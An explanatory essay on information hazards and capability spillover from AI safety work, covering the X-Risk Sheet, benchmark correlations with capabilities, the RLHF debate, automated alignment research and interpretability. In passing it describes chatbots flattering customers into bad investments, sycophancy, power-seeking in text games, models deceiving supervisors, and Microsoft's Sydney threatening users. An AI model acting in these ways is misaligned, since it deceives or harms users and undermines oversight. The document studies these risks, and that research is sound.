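Some of Bostrom's own categories don't fit easily with the condition that the information be true. He lists a role model hazard, the risk that bad examples corrupt us, and illustrates it with copycat suicides after widely reported deaths, an effect named after a novel. He also imagines a believer who obeys a scripture in everything and learns that it contains an instruction to drink sea water. Bostrom counts this case because the scripture really does contain the advice, even though the advice is false. By the same reasoning, almost any harmful fiction would count, since it is true that the fiction says what it says.

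Bostrom set false information aside because many of the ways it does harm are obvious. Separating it from true information is also practical because the remedies differ. People can answer a falsehood by publishing the truth, which takes little effort and usually does good in other ways. They can't correct a true finding, so they have to limit its spread or prepare for its misuse, and either response may deprive others of something useful.

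Bostrom's definition of an information hazard covers only true information, but a team judging a project in advance can't know whether the weakness it suspects in a safeguard is real. Even a mistaken paper might lead attackers to a real weakness. It seems best to keep Bostrom's definition and assess separately what harm false or invented material from the project could do.

### Embarrassing and uncomfortable facts

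Some people object that the label "information hazard" is now stretched to cover facts that are merely awkward. This is partly because Bostrom's paper lists the embarrassment hazard, in which disclosure hurts someone's feelings or reputation, and even the spoiler hazard, in which someone learns the result of a football match too early. Convergence Analysis accepts that such minor cases fit the definition but finds the concept most useful for large-scale risks. It also corrects people who use the term only for knowledge that harms the person who has it.

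The term's breadth causes trouble when people use it to justify secrecy for weak reasons. Suppose a company's testers find that its chatbot flatters customers into bad investments, and a manager calls the result an infohazard. Bostrom points out that information that helps the police arrest a criminal is a hazard to the criminal but can be good for everyone else. Likewise, the chatbot result threatens the company's reputation but helps its customers. Anyone who uses the label should therefore say who would be harmed, and how. Bostrom also warns that restrictions on information have often served special interests.

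Embarrassment can still harm the public. Bostrom cites a study which found that members of the committee that sets American interest rates voiced less dissent after the committee began publishing full transcripts of its meetings. A safety team might also stop writing down its doubts if every note became public. That is a reason to keep early discussions private, but it doesn't justify hiding what the testers found about the chatbot.

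## Capability spillover: what it is and how it is measured

A capability spillover is an increase in general capabilities caused by work meant to improve safety. It can happen even when researchers keep the safety method secret. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) calls it a capabilities externality and suggests how researchers can measure it.

They don't regard greater capabilities as bad in themselves. A more capable model makes fewer mistakes, but it can also do more damage if someone misuses it or loses control of it.

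### Three models

Suppose a team starts with model A, which often invents an answer when it doesn't know one. The team could turn it into model B, which admits ignorance more often but is no better at anything else, or model C, which admits ignorance more often and is also better at mathematics and coding. Both score higher than A on the safety metric. In Hendrycks and Mazeika's terms, only B is a clear improvement in safety, because C's extra capabilities might help or harm.

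Some goals that sound like safety lead naturally to model C. Truthfulness, for example, combines accuracy, calibration (being as confident as one's record justifies) and honesty. Improving accuracy also improves general capabilities, so Hendrycks and Mazeika advise safety researchers to work on calibration and honesty instead. They have a similar worry about training on human preferences, as in RLHF. People prefer smarter models, so a model that learns to write the summaries and code people like will tend to become more capable.

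Capabilities work can also improve safety scores without anyone intending it. Pretraining, for example, makes models more accurate and, in some ways, more robust. A higher safety score therefore doesn't show that a safety project achieved anything ordinary progress wouldn't have.

### Measuring differential progress

Differential progress means advancing safety by more than the general advance of capabilities would have advanced it anyway. To show it, Hendrycks and Mazeika ask researchers to take two steps:

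1. Measure how much the method improves a safety metric.
2. Measure whether the method can also raise general capabilities, using scores that tend to go with them, such as accuracy at recognising photographs or points won in video games.

Hendrycks and Mazeika use the example of anomaly detection, in which a model flags inputs unlike those it was trained on. A model that sorts photographs of animals should flag a bicycle instead of labelling it a goat. They plotted image models by accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and by how well the models detected anomalies. More accurate models tended to detect anomalies better, even without any special method. A method that moves a model along this trend improves detection only as much as the gain in accuracy would predict. But the plot also shows that researchers can improve detection without substantially improving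 accuracy.

The same comparison can be made with numbers. Suppose that across existing models, each extra point on a capability test is associated with 1.5 more points on a safety test. The differential gain is then the safety gain minus 1.5 times the capability gain. The figures below are invented.

| Change to the model | Safety | Capability | Safety gain expected from the trend | Differential gain |
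|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad method | +10 | +4 | 6 | +4 |
| Narrow method | +6 | 0 | 0 | +6 |
| Weak method | +5 | +4 | 6 | −1 |
| No safety method, just a larger model | +15 | +10 | 15 | 0 |

Of the first two methods, the broad one has the higher safety score, but the narrow one makes more differential progress. The weak method improves safety less than an ordinary gain of four capability points would have. It might still seem to pass AI Safety Camp's rule against projects that enhance capabilities more than safety, because it adds more safety points than capability points.

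The ranking depends on the trend. If each capability point went with only half a safety point, the broad method would gain 8 and the narrow one 6. The two methods tie when the trend is one for one. Researchers estimate the trend from whichever models they happen to include, so they should check whether a different selection would change the ranking.

The subtraction also treats extra capabilities as neutral. It takes six safety points off the broad method's gain but deducts nothing for any harm that the four capability points might do. That harm depends on how much sooner they bring more powerful systems. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest that more cautious researchers aim for almost no spillover, which would favour the narrow method whatever the trend.

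### The X-Risk Sheet

Hendrycks and Mazeika also designed a questionnaire, the X-Risk Sheet, for researchers to fill in about their own papers. "X-risk" is short for existential risk, one that could permanently curtail humanity's potential. Eight of the fifteen questions ask how the work would make advanced AI safer and whether its results are likely to hold up. Six are about the balance between safety and capabilities, and the last is for other comments.

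In the questions on balance, researchers explain how the work improves safety more than capabilities, and name a way it could speed up capabilities or bring dangers closer. They then tick boxes if the work advances tasks that capabilities researchers usually study, or helps with general goals such as efficiency, reasoning or planning. They tick another box if general intelligence or education predicts the skill being studied in people, and the last if the safety gain comes along with, or because of, a gain in capabilities.

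In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) include a completed sheet for their work on reading and changing a model's internal activity. For example, they look for a pattern of activity that goes with honesty, then strengthen it to make the model more honest. On the sheet, they write that the underlying model stays fixed and they only nudge its behaviour, so the work is "not improving general capabilities in any broad way". They warn that people may worry less about deceptive AI, which could encourage developers and countries to race harder. They did not tick the last two boxes, on human aptitude and on safety through capabilities.

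Their own results include some gains on ordinary tests. On five standard question-answering benchmarks, their reading method averaged about 68% accuracy across three sizes of the LLaMA-2 model, compared with about 62% for the usual approach of first showing the model a few sample questions and answers. The gain was under one percentage point on one benchmark and almost eleven on two others. In a separate experiment, training a model to be more honest also raised its accuracy on standard questions.

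The answer on the sheet could still be right despite these results. The reading method uses what the model already represents internally to help pick the right answer from the options given, and six points on such tests is hardly a broad gain in capabilities. But it is still a gain, and question answering is a general skill that the second step of the test should cover. The sheet would have been more informative if it had reported the six points and explained why they matter little.

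A completed sheet shows that the researchers considered spillover and gives critics a definite claim to check against the results, but it doesn't measure the spillover. Researchers also have an interest in judging their own work kindly, and here Hendrycks and Mazeika, who designed the questions, were among those who answered them. The blank sheet includes a warning that no single answer is decisive. A team that fills it in only when the paper is finished can still change what it publishes, but it's too late to choose a different project.

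### Safety benchmarks that track capabilities

The two-step test works best when the safety metric doesn't mostly measure capabilities. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked this for many common safety benchmarks. The title is their term for presenting a gain in capabilities as a gain in safety. They used models such as Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mixtral, which are far weaker than the leading models of 2026, so their figures are out of date.

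They collected scores on twelve capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the scores in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescaled the columns so that each had the same average and spread. Then they calculated the first principal component, the weighted combination of columns along which the models differ most. A model's total on this combination is its capability score. Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85, for example, while a very small Qwen model scored −7.56. The capability score accounted for about 71% of the variation in benchmark results among 26 chat models, and 78% among 27 base models, which have not had the later training that makes a chatbot.

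Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A rank correlation of 100% means that the order is the same, −100% means that it is reversed, and 0% means that the rankings have no consistent relation. They scored every safety benchmark so that higher meant safer. These are some of the results for chat models:

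| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability score |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Quality of replies over several turns, graded by an AI model | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Which of two anonymous models' replies people prefer | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of groups in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
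| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding social stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to get round safeguards | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking conduct in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the answer a user prefers | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge related to biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, which researchers used to measure alignment with human preferences, therefore behaved much like ordinary capability tests. Ren and colleagues called a correlation below 40% low and concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied largely tracked capabilities.

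A negative correlation means that more capable models did worse. They flattered users more and knew more about dangerous biology, so a developer couldn't improve these scores just by building a more capable model. However, a developer could do well on the WMDP benchmark by making a model ignorant of everything. Measuring the model's general capabilities would reveal this, because they would fall too.

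The correlations may change as developers change how they train models, so Ren and colleagues recommend reassessing benchmarks regularly. One of their examples is ANLI, a set of language questions that people wrote to fool the best models of the time. It may once have measured something distinct from capabilities, but by 2024 its correlation with them was 81.5%. The correlation for sycophancy, −66.8%, could weaken or even become positive if the developers of the most capable models trained them hard against flattery. Someone choosing a benchmark now should calculate its correlation on current models.

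### A correlation describes a benchmark, not a project

Suppose five models score 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 on capabilities, and 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 on safety. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is 100%. A team then raises the middle model's safety score from 40 to 48 without changing its capability score of 30. The order of the models stays the same, so the correlation is still 100%, even though the project had no measured spillover. The trend across the models is one safety point per capability point, so with no capability gain, all eight points count as differential gain.

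Calibration is a real example. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasts, averages the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, so lower is better. In a place where it rains on half of all days, one forecaster might give a 50% chance of rain every day and get a Brier score of 0.25. Another might give 90% on half the days and 10% on the rest, be right about those odds, and get 0.09. Both would be perfectly calibrated, but the second would score better because she knows more about the weather.

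Ren and colleagues found the same problem in language models. Brier scores had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of only 20.1%. Ren and colleagues accept that the Brier score may isolate calibration when researchers compare methods on a single model, but it misleads when they compare different models. They would still rather avoid such metrics, because researchers tend to abandon a rule like "keep the model the same" once a benchmark becomes popular. This is a good reason to prefer the measure of calibration error alone, but it doesn't show that every project using the Brier score improves capabilities.

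A similar problem affects their verdict on scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise systems that know more than they do. Researchers in this field use GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, and Ren and colleagues found that its scores had a 77.7% correlation with capabilities. But a model's own GPQA score needn't be the measure of success. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) describe an experimental design called sandwiching, in which a non-expert supervises a more knowledgeable model and an expert judges the result. Success is then measured by how much the method helps the non-expert. Ren and colleagues mention the argument that oversight methods could help with distinct safety problems, but reply that existing evaluations don't separate such problems from general capabilities. They consider it a mistake to treat scalable oversight as a distinct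 area of safety.

A low correlation between a safety measure and capabilities doesn't rule out spillover either, because the correlation doesn't reflect improvements a team makes to its tools. One team built 25 text adventure games to test whether AI agents behave morally. To finish its experiments in a reasonable time, the team modified a popular software library to generate text more efficiently. In their example sheet for this project, Hendrycks and Mazeika count the change as a contribution to capabilities research, but a minor one because other tools already offered similar gains in speed.

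The correlations are also less precise than their decimal places suggest. If the 26 chat models were a random sample, the usual margin of error would put Chatbot Arena's correlation anywhere from about 30% to 80%. The real uncertainty is larger because models from the same developer resemble each other. A correlation also doesn't prove that capabilities cause the higher safety scores. A company that can afford a large model can also afford more careful safety training, which may be why capabilities and safety scores rise together.

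A correlation shows how consistently safety and capability scores rise together, but not how steep the trend is, which a differential gain depends on. A benchmark can have a correlation near 100% even if its safety score rises by only a tenth of a point for each capability point. Building a more capable model would then raise the safety score very little.

### Effects that today's scores miss

A project can have no effect on capability scores now and still help capabilities later. Adversarial training makes a model resist attacks by training it on subtly altered inputs, such as photographs with changes too small for a person to notice. In the influential paper that Hendrycks and Mazeika use as an example, the method made image models less accurate on ordinary photographs and considerably more expensive to train. This was an ideal result by the two-step test, because safety improved and capabilities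 did not. But other researchers found that adversarial training could improve the overall performance of language models.

Hendrycks and Mazeika mention this on their example sheet but play it down as a one-off improvement with limited potential for more. They leave the boxes about capabilities unticked because the language-model results came from other work. That is fair to the original researchers, who perhaps couldn't have predicted the later use. But spillover has the same effect whoever publishes it, so someone judging a project beforehand should ask what other researchers might do with the method, as well as how it affects scores in the team's own experiments.

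The scores also may not show a fall in training costs. If a safety team finds a way to train the same model for half the money, the model's capability score stays the same and the spillover appears to be zero. But developers can now spend the savings on a larger model. The X-Risk Sheet covers this by including efficiency and scalability among its general goals. A team that relies on benchmark scores alone should compare models trained at equal cost.

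Because of these gaps, a measured gain is stronger evidence of spillover than a measured zero is of its absence. If a method raises capability scores by four points, the team knows there is some spillover, but if the scores don't change, the team knows only that it detected none with those tests on those models.

### Whether safety work needs more capable models

Some researchers object that they can't avoid advancing capabilities, because some dangers appear only in models that reason and plan well. On this view, a team that wants to study how a model might deceive its supervisors over a month-long task first needs a model that can carry out such a task.

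Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that researchers can already make progress on many important and neglected safety problems without new capabilities. Many other people are working on capabilities, so safety researchers can wait and study the resulting models. They also reject the argument that a company with unusually good motives should race ahead of its rivals. They doubt that anyone can reliably keep a large lead, and even if someone could, spending more on safety research might reduce the danger further.

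The advice to wait is convincing for most individual projects. Outside researchers can rent very capable models, so they seldom need to build one themselves. But if a dangerous ability comes into wide use almost as soon as it appears, researchers who waited will have little time to develop safeguards. Hendrycks and Mazeika themselves stress the value of starting early, citing an estimate that about 75% of safety-critical decisions are made early in a system's development. Researchers can do some of that early work on weaker models, as they did with anomaly detection. If that isn't possible, a team might reasonably accept some spillover, but it should first check whether another developer is about to produce the capability anyway.

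## How much a capability spillover matters

A team that expects some spillover still has to decide how much it matters. Someone who thinks the spillover makes the project harmful relies on four premises:

1. Faster progress in AI capabilities is bad.
2. The project speeds that progress up.
3. Other people would not have made the same advance soon anyway.
4. The project's safety gain does not outweigh the acceleration.

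If any of the first three is false, the spillover does little or no harm. If only the fourth is false, the project does some harm but is still worth running.

### Whether faster progress is bad

In September 2026, several heads of AI companies joined those who want more time to develop safeguards. Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier", and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX also asked for a coordinated slowdown. Amodei wrote that progress had become dramatically faster since the summer, mainly because AI systems were getting better at building their successors, according to a Cypriot news report (Politis, *Διχασμένοι οι κολοσσοί της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης για την ανάπτυξή της*). One of Anthropic's leading researchers had resigned shortly before these calls (TechRadar, *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*). *Tech leaders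 take opposing positions on AI slowdown* (Gonzalez, 2026) mentions a researcher's warning that AI was spiralling out of control.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks, until January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reported that smaller research runs would continue and make up some of the lost time.

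Others reject a slowdown. President Trump told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta prefers market-led safeguards, and Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, sees no need for new rules. None of these statements settles the matter. Company heads see their own systems before anyone else, but a company that is ahead may welcome a slowdown that also binds its rivals, and a slowdown would reduce a chip maker's sales.

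Paul Christiano, who led early work on RLHF at OpenAI, gives a more substantial objection in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argues that if researchers hold back useful methods, people will underestimate AI systems for longer, and change will come more abruptly when they find out. He also expects most of the effective safety work to happen once researchers have systems much closer to being dangerous. A reader replied that people could still decide not to rush at that point, and that advanced systems would help reckless people as well as careful ones.

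If Christiano is right, a day of acceleration matters less early on than later. He thinks that bringing a wake-up call like ChatGPT forward by a week did no major harm, partly because people did so little work on reducing AI risk in a week of 2018. By the same reasoning, losing a week in 2026 does more harm, since many more people could have used it for that work. People who expect AI to bring large benefits, such as new medicines, would also have to subtract the value of getting those a week sooner from the harm.

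### Estimating the acceleration

A rough estimate of how much a project speeds up progress needs three numbers:

expected acceleration = chance of adoption × days gained × share not made up by rediscovery

The chance of adoption is the chance that developers will use the method in their most capable systems. The days gained are how much sooner powerful AI would arrive if they did, assuming nobody else ever found the method. The last number is the share of this gain that remains after accounting for others finding the method later.

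Suppose a safety team develops a training method with a modest side benefit. It estimates a 20% chance of adoption, a gain of ten days and a remaining share of a quarter:

0.2 × 10 × 0.25 = 0.5 day

The team might also stumble on a much larger insight. If it puts the chance of this at 1% and the gain at 100 days, the expected acceleration is 0.01 × 100 × 0.25 = 0.25 day. That brings the total to 0.75 day, but the total depends heavily on the 1% estimate.

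| Chance of a large insight | Ordinary case | Large insight | Total | Share from the large insight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5 day | 0.25 day | 0.75 day | 33% |
| 2% | 0.5 day | 0.5 day | 1 day | 50% |
| 5% | 0.5 day | 1.25 days | 1.75 days | 71% |

At a probability of 5%, the rare case accounts for most of the expected acceleration, so a team that estimates only the ordinary case may miss most of it.

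Christiano thinks people usually overestimate the effects of capability spillovers. Safety researchers are a small fraction of the people working on AI, they aren't trying to speed it up, and each extra researcher in a crowded field adds less than the last. This is a good argument about the average project. It is weaker if a few ideas produce most of the progress, because the rare project that finds one could have a much larger effect than the average.

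### How concentrated progress is

Some evidence suggests that progress is concentrated in this way. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) studied how better methods reduced the computation needed to train a language model. They removed improvements from a small model one at a time, then compared how different designs benefited from extra computation.

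Gundlach and colleagues estimate that by 2023 the improvements they studied had cut the computation needed for a given performance by a factor of about 3,360. Replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer, which underlies today's language models, contributed a factor of 352. A better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it learns from contributed 3.7, and the other improvements together contributed 2.6. Because these factors multiply, they compare the factors' logarithms. On that scale, the transformer accounts for 72% of the gain, and the two largest changes together account for 88%.

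Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these figures from models with at most 29 million parameters to far larger ones. They also left out newer advances, such as training models to reason. An earlier estimate put the total gain at a factor of 22,000, which leaves a factor of about 6.5 unexplained. Even if many small improvements made up that gap, the two large changes together would still account for about 72% of the total.

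The same experiments suggest that a large insight can be hard to recognise. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a fairly poor level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. A safety team that tests a method only on small models might therefore mistake a large spillover for a modest one.

But the transformer came from ordinary language researchers at Google, as Christiano points out, not from safety research. A 1% chance of a large insight is probably far too high for a typical safety project. If one project in 5,000 finds one, the expected acceleration in the example falls from 0.25 day to 0.005 day. Even if the insight were worth 1,000 days, the expected acceleration would be only 0.05 day. A team needs a specific reason to expect more, such as looking for a new network design.

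### "Someone else will do it within months"

Many researchers reject the third premise. The forum post *Considerations for trading off capabilities and safety impacts of AI research*, written when GPT-2 was a recent model, describes a rough consensus that safety researchers needn't worry much about advancing capabilities. According to the post, the best argument for this view is that someone else will likely do the work anyway, probably within six months. Its author had avoided several ambitious capabilities projects, and each time someone else did the project soon afterwards.

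The author mostly accepts the argument but worries that researchers believe it because they want to carry on with their work. The author's own experience is also weaker evidence than it looks, because an abandoned idea is easier to notice when someone else publishes it than when nobody does.

Even if another team would have found the method later, finding it first still causes some acceleration. Suppose the method would bring powerful AI ten days sooner, with that gain spread evenly over the two years before it arrives. If another team would have found it after six months, the first team is responsible for only the first quarter of that period, or 2.5 days. This is one way to arrive at the share of 0.25 in the formula. If the other team would have found it after two weeks, the first team would be responsible for about 0.2 day.

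Secrecy makes the effect of a spillover harder to estimate. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that a leading company may be able to keep its improvements from spreading to the rest of the industry. A safety team that publishes a method may therefore save rivals months of work on something the leader already knows. If the team works at a company that keeps the method secret, fewer developers will adopt it, but the company may keep its advantage for longer.

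Even when researchers are each right that their own work is replaceable, their combined decisions can also matter. If three teams would each publish the same method in the same month, no single team brings it forward by much. But if all three held back, it might arrive a year later. The formula measures the effect of one team's decision, so it can't be used to estimate the effect of a shared rule.

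### Work that needs time in sequence

The fourth premise requires comparing the safety gained with the time lost. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, thinks passing AI Safety Camp's test of advancing safety more than capabilities isn't enough. In his view, most research of this kind does more harm than good, because it uses up time that some safety work needs.

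Soares illustrates this with a toy model in which aligning a powerful AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 divide into five-year pieces that people can do in parallel, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 consist of four 25-year pieces that adding people can't shorten, because each step within a piece depends on the one before.

Suppose powerful AI is 25 and a half years away. A project that completes 300 person-years of the parallel work but brings powerful AI forward by a year would make it impossible to finish the safety work in time, even though the project would look like a great success by a simple count of person-years.

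Soares thinks real alignment research resembles work that has to be done in sequence, because a skilled newcomer usually starts in a new direction instead of speeding up an existing one. If he's right, time is the main constraint, and a project shouldn't give up time to get work done that others could do in parallel.

But most projects take away much less than a year. Suppose the gap between the end of the sequential work and the arrival of powerful AI is equally likely to fall anywhere in a twenty-year range, or about 7,300 days, that includes both finishing in time and finishing too late. Losing half a day then lowers the chance of finishing in time by about 0.007 percentage points. A project that loses half a day but raises the chance of a good outcome by 0.01 percentage points is still worth running, though only just. Soares's distinction is therefore a reason to give each lost day a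 lot of weight, but not to reject every project that has some spillover.

When the sequential work can begin also matters. If a line of research needs a model that doesn't exist yet, acceleration before that model arrives brings forward both the start of the research and its deadline, so the time between them may stay the same. Acceleration after the model arrives shortens that time. This is a large part of the disagreement between Soares and Christiano, who thinks the most useful safety work comes late.

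### The dispute over RLHF

Christiano saw RLHF as a first step toward later methods. He first wrote about the approach in 2015 and worked on it at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. Before then, most machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical. He wanted a working version so researchers could study where it failed and build on it. One planned successor was debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge an answer.

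RLHF also made models much more useful. In 2022, OpenAI reported on InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 language model trained with RLHF. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Later that year, OpenAI released ChatGPT, also trained with RLHF.

The original GPT-3 isn't the right baseline, however, because without RLHF developers could still have used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate good answers. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 this way, on answers that reviewers rated highly, and had trained its successor, text-davinci-003, with RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest difference. One commenter found ChatGPT clearly better at conversation than the older model, but others pointed out that the newer models might also have learned from different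 data.

In his 2023 defence of his work on RLHF, Christiano argues that RLHF mattered little to revenue when he worked on it, and that others would have developed it once it became important to revenue. He "wildly" guesses that his work on RLHF and early language models sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years, and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two guesses are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

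His main critic in the replies thought the effect was much larger. The critic estimated that ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to AI investment and set off a race between Google and Microsoft, and credited RLHF with at least half of this. Christiano replied that $10 billion was perhaps 2–5% of a year's total, on the critic's broad definition of AI investment. He thought that such an increase for a single year would bring powerful AI forward by less than a week. The critic expected this money to speed up progress three to five times as much as other AI investment because more of it would go directly towards powerful general systems. Allowing for other effects of the release, they ended up with these estimates:

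| Whose estimate | What it covers | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His work from 2017 to 2020 | A few days |
| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks |
| The critic | The release of ChatGPT | 8–16 weeks |

If RLHF deserves half the credit for ChatGPT, the critic's figure becomes four to eight weeks. Christiano would give RLHF much less credit. He thinks ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and people hadn't noticed how good language models had become, which he thinks they would have done by the release of GPT-4 at the latest.

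The critic later pointed to Sydney, the Microsoft chatbot that threatened and insulted users in early 2023. If Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, as one observer guessed, its failure suggested that the alternatives weren't good enough for a commercial product. Christiano thought Microsoft had trained it badly, since older models without RLHF didn't repeat themselves the way Sydney did. A single chatbot with an uncertain history can't settle this, but it suggests that average quality is a poor measure of commercial value, because a company may care more about avoiding a few terrible answers.

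Another commenter objected to Christiano's defence, arguing that his work made no difference if others would have developed RLHF anyway, and did harm if they wouldn't have. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano answers that doing things sooner matters a great deal, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. He is right that the objection leaves out timing, but timing affects the harm too. If others would have developed RLHF a year later, the project gets credit for a year of earlier safety work and blame for a year of earlier commercial use.

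The value of the earlier start is also uncertain. Christiano concedes that most of the follow-up work didn't succeed with the models of the time. Methods such as debate needed models about a hundred times larger than he had expected before they became interesting. Safety researchers could therefore have waited for others to develop RLHF and worked on something else in the meantime. This weakens the case for the project more than the argument about ChatGPT does, because it reduces the benefit even if the acceleration was only a few days.

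The critic also recalls, with some doubt, that Christiano had earlier argued that RLHF couldn't be a major commercial obstacle, since capabilities researchers would otherwise have been working on it. This argument is a poor guide for judging a project beforehand, because every useful method goes through a period when hardly anyone is working on it.

### People, money and attention

Christiano thinks safety researchers' part in training language models is a better argument that they did harm than their work on RLHF. Safety work can also speed up AI through people, for example when staff leave evaluation groups to build more capable systems, and through the money and attention it attracts. ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months, and much of its effect on the industry came from that attention.

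Schmied credits the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic partly to safety activity. If that is right, it is the largest spillover of this kind. Altman wrote in 2023 that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had helped DeepMind get funding and had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also funds safety research, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021.

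These facts show influence but don't show how much later powerful AI would have come without it. Altman may also have been teasing Yudkowsky, who wants AI development to stop. Google already had strong researchers and computers, and its staff invented the transformer without any help from the safety field. Christiano says he and his critic generally differ on such questions because he gives more weight to underlying conditions and his critic gives more to chance events. Someone who shares Christiano's view would think similar companies would soon have appeared anyway.

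Even a small speedup from founding an AI company would be large compared with the effect of most research projects. Suppose that, without one company, powerful AI would have arrived a year later if nobody else had filled the gap, but others would have made up 90% of that year. The company then brought powerful AI forward by about 36 days, as much as 72 projects that each speed it up by half a day. Safety-minded founders may also have made the industry more careful, which would count in their favor. Anthropic's six-week delay is an example, although the company may make up part of that time and its rivals don't have to wait.

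Someone planning a small technical study can mostly ignore effects of this size, but a funder or an organiser who trains hundreds of people can't, because their work has its effects mainly through money and careers.

### Automated alignment research

AI systems can now do some safety research, and the tools for this might also speed up capabilities research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a system in which five AI agents work on one fault in a small model, such as deception or flattery. The agents, which run on Claude Opus 4.8, read earlier research, propose a training method and write it up. If a monitoring model approves the code, they train the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scores the result, and the agents share what they learn and try again for up to 48 hours.

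The agents' best methods reduced all ten faults that Chen and colleagues studied, and the improvements carried over to a test the agents hadn't seen and to larger models. Experienced researchers proposed methods for seven of the faults, and on those the agents did better than the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents, because only they could revise their methods. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while Chen and colleagues paid the researchers $150 an hour.

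Very little in this loop depends on the target being a safety score. Someone who replaced the tests of deception with tests of mathematics would have an automated capabilities researcher, and Chen and colleagues have published their code. Their checks reject a training method that significantly lowers general capabilities but not one that raises them, so they protect a model's usefulness without limiting spillover. Their experiments also suggest ways to improve the loop. In single runs, removing the shared forum or the literature review made the agents less successful, which is useful to know whatever the agents are working on.

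A large spillover is less likely because similar systems already exist. *ReSI* (2026), which describes another automated loop for safety, lists several earlier systems that improve their own code or research methods, mainly for coding and research tasks. Developers of such systems have less to learn from a version for safety. If there is a 10% chance that they adopt something from it, the gain is five days, and the remaining share is a tenth, the expected acceleration is 0.05 days. The estimate would be higher if the safety version were unusually good at managing groups of agents.

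A more serious worry is that automation in general helps capabilities more than safety. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, point out that capabilities researchers can usually measure what they want, so they can train a model, test it, adjust the training and repeat. Alignment researchers can't safely release a powerful model to see whether it does something terrible, so they have to judge from indirect evidence, which people often do badly. Chen and colleagues chose faults with good benchmarks, where this problem is smallest.

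They also tried the method on a much stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Sonnet 5 took about 60 hours to develop the training data, and the resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the released model. The winning method used only about 2,400 examples. If that holds more widely, developers could do part of their alignment training faster and at lower cost, which would help safety but might also let them release new models sooner.

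Automation helps less with work whose steps must happen one after another. The agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took about half an hour to train. Chen and colleagues warn that harder faults may appear only when a model works for days, which would make safety improve more slowly than capabilities. Capabilities research faces these limits too. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes one scenario in which they slow growth after automation and another in which they prevent an explosion. Whether automated research gives safety more or less time to catch up depends on whether safety or capabilities research reaches these limits first.

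## Interpretability research: does understanding models make them stronger?

Some interpretability researchers worry that their findings will help developers build more capable systems. This risk is less obvious than with RLHF, which changes how a model behaves and so could also make it more useful. Interpretability researchers mostly study models that other people have already trained.

Hobbhahn and Chan (2023), in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, examine this worry. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of the field that tries to work out the steps by which a network arrives at its outputs, much as someone might take a lock apart to see why only one key opens it. The argument for the worry goes like this:

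1. People who understand a system can improve it more easily.
2. Interpretability research helps people understand neural networks.
3. So it will help them build more capable networks, and the better the research works, the more it will help.

This alone doesn't make the research harmful. For that, the help it gives to capabilities must also outweigh the help it gives to safety.

### Whether understanding leads to improvement

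Hobbhahn and Chan support the first step with the example of medicine, which improved as people learned more biology. But they add that most advances in AI have come from broad insights combined with trial and error, not from a detailed understanding of networks. A developer can train a model in twenty slightly different ways and keep the best version without learning why it was better.

As models grow and tinkering becomes too expensive, researchers may start looking to interpretability for ideas. A researcher can afford many wrong guesses when each test costs $1,000, but not when it costs $10 million. A commenter on Soares's *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023) had doubted that interpretability would lead to capability gains, but came to take the possibility more seriously.

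Hobbhahn and Chan describe three ways in which the research could help capabilities:

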